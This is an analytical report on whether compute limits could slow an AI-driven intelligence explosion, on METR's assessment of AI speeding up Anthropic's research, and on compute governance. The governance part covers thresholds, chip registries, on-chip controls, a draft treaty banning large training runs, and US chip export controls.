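Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. That increase would take five years at today's pace if software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, as Ho judges most likely, and more than ten if it is improving threefold. An explosion of that size would therefore be impossible if AI could speed up progress by at most 2x or 4x. A maximum speedup of 32x would be more than enough, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

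Even at 4x, one of the lower limits, a developer would make a year's software progress in three months. But close to any of these limits, the speed of progress is proportional to compute, and even doubling the number of AI researchers would barely increase it. Compute would then be the leading developer's binding constraint more clearly than it is now.

The caps also depend on labor's weight, a, which nobody has measured well. With r = −0.5, the cap is 2x if a is 0.3, 4x if a is 0.5, and 11x if a is 0.7.

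AI researchers run on chips, just as their experiments do. With equally good models, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments. Under the formula, its research output is a tenth of the leader's, whatever the value of r. Today a company short of chips can make up some of the difference by hiring talented people. If AI took over research, hiring would no longer help, and an embargo would hold back a follower's own research more than it does now, though the follower could still copy what the leader had found.

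### What developers' past spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected data on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company changed its mix of staff and compute as prices changed. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by raising compute per employee by more than 10%, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are good substitutes.

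Their answer depends on how they define the second input. Defining it as research compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no maximum speed. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had bought so much more of it that they seemed to be replacing researchers with compute.

Their other version used the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the largest training runs. These became more expensive over the decade because training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their research budgets on compute, as buyers do when something becomes more expensive and they cannot replace it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

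Whitfill and Wu prefer the version based on near-frontier experiments and conclude that compute could seriously limit an intelligence explosion. They rightly do not put great weight on this result. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. This suggests that research used far more than a third as much compute as training, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

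The high figure is also fragile. A reader pointed out that better software makes experiments cheaper, just as cheaper chips do. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. If a is 0.5, that would cap progress at about 270 times today's speed. An elasticity one standard error lower would cap it at about 14 times, so the data are compatible with almost any position in the debate.

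### Davidson's replies and the answers to them

Epoch AI had based its compute objection on economists' estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. That estimate, 0.7, makes r about −0.4 and the maximum speed about 6x. Other economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labor by thousands or more. They also tend to describe the short run. Over longer periods, companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and r moves closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

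The factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it is plausible that better researchers would speed up progress, because they waste fewer experiments.

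He also replies that the objection wrongly treats the number of research experiments as fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. In the example above, doubling efficiency would double both the AI researchers and the experiments, so the second doubling would take nine months again.

A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better software does not increase their number because it makes both the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient. Davidson replies that researchers may learn what they need from smaller tests. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than total AI compute, yet software progress did not slow. But developers' total compute and research staff both grew enormously over those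 years, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stood still. And if some of the best innovations show their value only in large runs, smaller tests would miss them.

Davidson also finds the low maximum speeds implausible in themselves. He asks how much faster software would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined the effort today with no extra chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, come up with much better ideas and optimize every part of the process. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He thinks a maximum below 10x is implausible and one below 30x somewhat so, which puts r between −0.2 and 0. Much of his case rests on this judgment, which draws on conversations with AI researchers but not measurements. He accepts that a skeptic could simply insist the maximum is low.

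His last reply is that there are several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models or having models generate their own training data. Developers would need only one route that a shortage of compute does not block. But a route that needs few chips could run out of improvements early.

Overall, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, as he defines it, at 10% to 40%. He expected compute to slow it mainly in its later stages, once AI supplied many thousands of times as much research labor as people do. The table shows why. With ten times the labor, the speed is 2.8x for r = −0.2 and 3.2x for r = 0, a difference too small to measure.

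### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI labor already contributes to research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

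METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. Anthropic offered one team member a job during the period. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A finding of rapid progress could have helped sell the shares or supported the call for a slowdown.

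Readers must take much of the result on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying the details could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would bear most directly on compute. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable.

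The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the Anthropic-only analysis may underrate the company's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. These figures all come from well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of the tests.

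METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw early signs that this might change soon.

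For AI to double the overall rate of progress, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The required increase may now be closer to ten times, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas.

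Other figures are compatible with hers but much rougher. Anthropic employees informally reported that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of the same quality and no wordier, he calculated that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

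### Other explanations for the speed-up

nostalgebraist, who suspects that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic late, points out that it shows up in Epoch AI's public index as well as in the internal one. If AI assistance had brought a further doubling on top of the one that reasoning models brought in 2024, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. They are improving about twice as fast.

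Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress stayed fast through 2026. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's account.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-time jump like this inflates a growth rate measured over one year. However, according to Mowshowitz, adding scores from recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x, which is evidence against the jump being the full explanation.

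Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, while experiments use a separate pool of chips. If AI made researchers several times as productive, they would have several times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand experiment compute to match. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labor and K is experiment compute. If both grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applied to METR's 80%, this attributes about 44% to AI labor and about 36% to experiment compute.

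Tadepalli infers what a sensible company would have done, without figures for what Anthropic did. Chips were scarce in 2026, and using more of them for experiments meant taking them from training or from paying customers. But Anthropic clearly had many more chips to divide up than before. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A record of its experiment compute over the past two years would do much to settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute and publishes a first snapshot of the company's own figures, but a snapshot cannot show whether growth sped up.

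### Which views of the bottleneck survive

In the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, extra research labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks METR's result is evidence against this view but does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

Under the formula, an observed speedup would only loosely constrain r. Suppose AI labor alone doubled the speed of software progress while experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. This would rule out r = −1, because no amount of labor could produce a doubling at that value. The doubling would take 5.8 times as much labor if r = −0.5, about 4.5 times if r = −0.2, and exactly 4 times if r = 0. Estimates of the actual increase in labor range from 2 to 12 times, which is far too imprecise to tell these three cases apart, even though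 r = −0.5 limits the speedup to 4x and r = 0 sets no limit.

Even r = −1 remains possible if the assumption is wrong. With that value, a 1.3x speed-up, the low end of METR's range, would require less than twice the labor. And if Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects, the extra chips may account for much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI.

METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a low cap, but METR is not confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The forecast also assumes that Anthropic can keep adding compute, so it does not cover a company whose supply of chips stopped growing.

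Davidson changed his mind more about timing than about the strength of the feedback loop. He now expects AI to automate research sooner than he used to, because it is already contributing more, and improving faster, than he had realized. He also thinks an explosion is somewhat more likely, mainly because a given gain in capability seems to produce more useful research labor than he had expected. He changed his view only slightly on whether that labor can overcome a shortage of compute. He notes that progress could slow greatly if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithms help only at larger scales.

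### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

For much of the previous year, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had expected slower progress than the scenario described. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

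Better coding agents soon moved the forecasts the other way, toward earlier dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

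METR's assessment caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That put the company five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

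The change is very large given that it rests on a single estimate that outsiders cannot fully check. If reinforcement learning or additional experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, the 1.7x figure is too high and the case for 2027 is weaker. Davidson, who takes METR's findings largely at face value, is still less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will accelerate once AI has automated research.

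The forecast also does not depend on AI overcoming a fixed supply of compute. Most of the chips developers will use in 2027 will come from existing factories, and the total stock is still at least doubling each year. AI could therefore automate research on schedule even if r is well below zero. The limit on compute would start to matter later, when AI labor was growing much faster than the supply of chips.

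## How rules on compute would restrict who can train advanced AI

If AI systems take over AI research, a developer will need chips to run them as well as their experiments. A government that controlled the chips could then slow both the developer's research and its training runs. But apart from export controls, the laws in force at the end of 2026 only require large developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Rules that would stop a training run have only been proposed.

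### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing compute. Governments can detect large clusters of AI chips, count the chips, and withhold them from particular users. Only a few companies make the chips. The paper rates the other inputs to AI, and finished models, on the same four properties.

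| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The low scores for finished models help explain why Sastry and colleagues want to regulate training as well as use. Rules on use alone might come too late, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it on relatively few chips, which a regulator would struggle to find. A single copy could also do great harm, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

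The ratings date from February 2024, and the largest sites have since become easier to detect. One of the big clusters of that time had 20,000 H100s and drew about 25 megawatts, while developers now plan sites of over a gigawatt. But some leading models no longer need the largest sites. The 30,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months would draw about 38 megawatts at the same power per chip, and many ordinary data centers use that much. Satellite photographs of the building would not show what the chips inside are computing.

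Chips are much easier to withhold than ideas. A chip can do only one job at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict a new method of encryption. Withholding chips has become easier as renting has grown, because five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute and could refuse a customer. But a rule on new sales would not cover the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had already sold by the end of 2025.

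Counting chips is simple, but counting the compute used to develop a particular model is harder. A regulator must decide how to treat lower-precision calculations, synthetic training data and the many experiments before the final run. It also needs honest figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US rules relied on numbers reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

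The concentration of suppliers has held up best. More companies, including Google and Amazon, now design AI chips that are produced in large numbers, but they still depend on TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Ansari warns that this concentration will not last indefinitely and could end at about the time the most useful technical controls are ready.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

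A compute threshold is a training size, in FLOP, above which a rule applies. Existing rules let developers train models of any size but impose duties on those who exceed the threshold. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $14 million and one at the 10^26 FLOP threshold about $140 million, so small developers' runs fall below both.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules are in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but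 the threshold would not stop a company from training it.

An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs to the US federal government. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of November 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026) in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

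California, New York and Illinois have instead passed their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general has already created a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

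New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must publish reports about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so the largest fine would equal about half an hour of its compute budget. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

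These state laws may not last. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 10^26 line also misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took less compute than that.

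### Licenses, customer checks and chip registries

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before starting a large training run. None of the state or EU laws above requires this. A regulator could use the same thresholds, but it would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, and it would need a way to find developers who never applied.

Cloud companies could help regulators find large training runs. A government could require them to record who owns each customer and what the customer wants the chips for, much as banks must identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. Providers already have much of the other information needed, because they track chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. A provider could alert the regulator once a customer had used, say, a tenth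 of that, without looking at the customer's code or data.

A cluster's power use and network traffic can also indicate what it is doing. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software used these signals to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work, and providers can't see what a customer does with other providers. Biden's order included identity checks on foreign customers, but it is no longer in force, and a general duty for cloud companies to check customers' identities is still only a proposal.

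A chip registry would record each advanced chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. The technology is not difficult, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips advanced enough to need registering. No international registry exists, though, and each year of delay adds millions of chips that officials would later have to trace through sales records.

### Controls built into the chips

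The chips themselves could also help enforce the rules. The simplest proposal is to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. One study that Ansari relies on estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could run the software. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts location tracking in its lowest category of readiness.

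A meter on the chip could count its operations and stop the chip at a set limit. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design places a second processor in a sealed case, where it would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Another design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each of which needs a new cryptographic license to let the chip keep working. Ten thousand of these switches would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Several governments could share control of the licenses, so no large training run could begin without their joint approval.

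| Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds that trigger duties | In force in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 |
| Export controls on chips | In force |
| License to begin a large training run | Proposal |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Technically simple; the 2023 US order no longer applies |
| International chip registry | Proposal that needs little new technology |
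| Location checks | Proposal; software could run on some existing chips |
| Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches | Proposal that needs years of research |
| Joint government approval built into chips | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and chips with one would take another four years to become common. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is far too late if AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects.

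*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that depends partly on this hardware. Chips would halt at a FLOP limit and need renewable licenses, while registries, customer checks and production quotas would keep them from reaching unauthorized users. The paper argues that the system needs all three kinds of measures, technical, tracking and legal, and would fail if one were missing. By that standard, governments cannot build the whole system yet. A ban that began sooner would have to rely on human inspections of data centers.

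### A draft treaty to ban large training runs

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most complete plan for such a ban. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building it. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits as AI changed.

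| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance disclosure of code and data, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

The main limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict, at a hundredth of New York's threshold and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same compute over time. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

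The draft would still fail if a developer could break the limit on chips that nobody watched. It therefore allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one. At 40% utilization, its speed would be:

16 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

To reach the banned size, it would have to run for:

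10^24 FLOP ÷ (6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 156 million seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favorable to a cheater. If the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and reach 50% utilization, the chips need only two years.

| Limit | Time at 40% utilization | Time with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
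| 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit on new models | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit would do much more to prevent new models than changes to existing ones. Developers have already released powerful models for anyone to download, and an unmonitored cluster could reach the limit on further training within months. Much of the recent progress in AI came from further training.

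### Finding the chips and watching them

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every larger cluster, register it and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips. Existing large data centers could become monitored facilities, while most smaller clusters would have to move. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and factories that could not be monitored would have to stop making chips.

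Officials searching for computing sites could start with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Even a small gap in the inventory could matter. Missing 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would leave out about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, those chips could do 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours and 10^26 in two weeks. Most missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and a site that large would be hard to hide. But a government hiding chips on purpose could gather enough to break the limit quickly without such a big site. Mutual confidence between states therefore matters more than finding every small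 owner.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator reported. They could also fit slower cables between chips. Training a large model usually requires much faster connections than running one, so the owner could still run models for customers but not train large ones. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

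The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption already looks weak. Scher and colleagues accepted that a treaty would also need to control inference once AI could automate much of AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this point is now closer. To control inference, inspectors would have to learn what the models were working on, which is far more intrusive than checking whether they were in training.

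The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence effort. Either could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and if the Executive Council approved unanimously, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Because approval must be unanimous, either of the council's two founding members could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to decide what to do without seeing the site.

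### Limits on research

The draft also bans some research, because more efficient methods would gradually make a fixed limit on chips ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do the work of 16 within three years. If that trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

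The research ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations, which is more practical because there are few leading researchers. But ideas are easier to hide than data centers, and a few people with ordinary computers could continue forbidden work.

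### What would happen to a state that refused

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement. They suggest starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs, and adding limits later. They estimate that a US pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

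Other states would have a practical reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips and the equipment to make them. The draft would, however, let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and travel bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A withdrawing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

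Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which does not need a treaty. As Barnett and colleagues summarize it, each state would deter the others from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. States would also restrict chip exports and protect their models from theft, to keep the technology from terrorists and other rogue groups.

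The large data centers that inspectors could find would also be the easiest to attack, which makes the threat of attack plausible as long as frontier training needs them. The threat weakens if smaller or scattered clusters are enough, or if the attacker learns of a project only after it has produced a model that others can copy. A state might also mistake an ordinary data center for a dangerous project. Attacking a nuclear power could start a war that did more harm than delaying its project was worth, and a leader who expected the attacker to hold back might go ahead with the project. The draft treaty would reduce the risk of mistakes by setting out warnings and conditions for stopping, but it would face the same problem if a nuclear power refused to comply.

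### Cost, concentrated power and mistrust

A ban would be very expensive. Companies were spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it because they expected better models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and give up useful technology, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and that people could keep the benefits of existing AI. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts a risk of that size, but someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller, or that a ban would merely give the lead to a state that cheated, could reasonably reject it.

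Control over compute would also give governments a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and that officials could abuse their authority over who may use chips. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, using methods that reveal as little as possible, and reserving these controls for harms that governments must prevent in advance. A switch that could disable chips remotely would increase the risks, and Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for a single authority to control one. Several governments could share control, but nobody has worked out the details.

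Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power more, because one to ten people might control it. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it does not show that a two-country council with a veto over the world's AI would use its power well. Other countries would have little say in the limits the council set. The draft requires a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the treaty.

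Mistrust between the United States and China may be the hardest obstacle. Rivals have accepted inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles under arms treaties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But treaties have also failed at times, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Ansari argues that AI inspectors should copy the agency's standard, which allows equipment that can be cheated as long as cheating leaves evidence. That works only if the evidence appears before a forbidden training run is finished, and with enough hidden chips, a run could finish in days.

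The verification methods that are ready now require the most trust. Barnett and colleagues rate regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers as ready to use, but both would bring foreign officials into places that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Remote checks through the chips would be less intrusive, but they need secure hardware that does not yet exist. As a simpler alternative, Barnett and colleagues suggest stopping production of new AI chips, because each side could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that the other's fabs were idle. That would require much less access but would not restrict chips already in use.

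## What US chip export controls have done to Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit Chinese AI developers' access to compute. This is the largest and longest attempt to deny a rival compute, so its results are the best evidence on whether denial works. The results are hard to interpret because the rules kept changing and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

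### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules in October 2022. They restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that were just within the limits. One of them, the H800, did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

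BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From November 2023, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it by then.

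In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure whether some older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without a license. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, stating that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along.

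The government also changed its mind about which chips China could buy directly. In April 2025 it began to require licenses for the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, and three months later it told Nvidia that it would grant them. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to sell China chips as powerful as the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. It now considers them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must show that US customers have enough chips and have the exported chips tested in the United States. The total computing power exported may not exceed half of what US customers receive, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

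Critics of such sales point out that making even an older chip uses factory capacity that could make a newer one. Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026) relays the argument that each chip sold to a competitor is one fewer for American companies and their allies. But the sales may be smaller than either side expected. Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers have avoided US chips even where licenses exist.

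### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, the controls had a large gap because they covered the sale of chips but mostly not their rental. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips that someone else owned in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is meant to close that gap.

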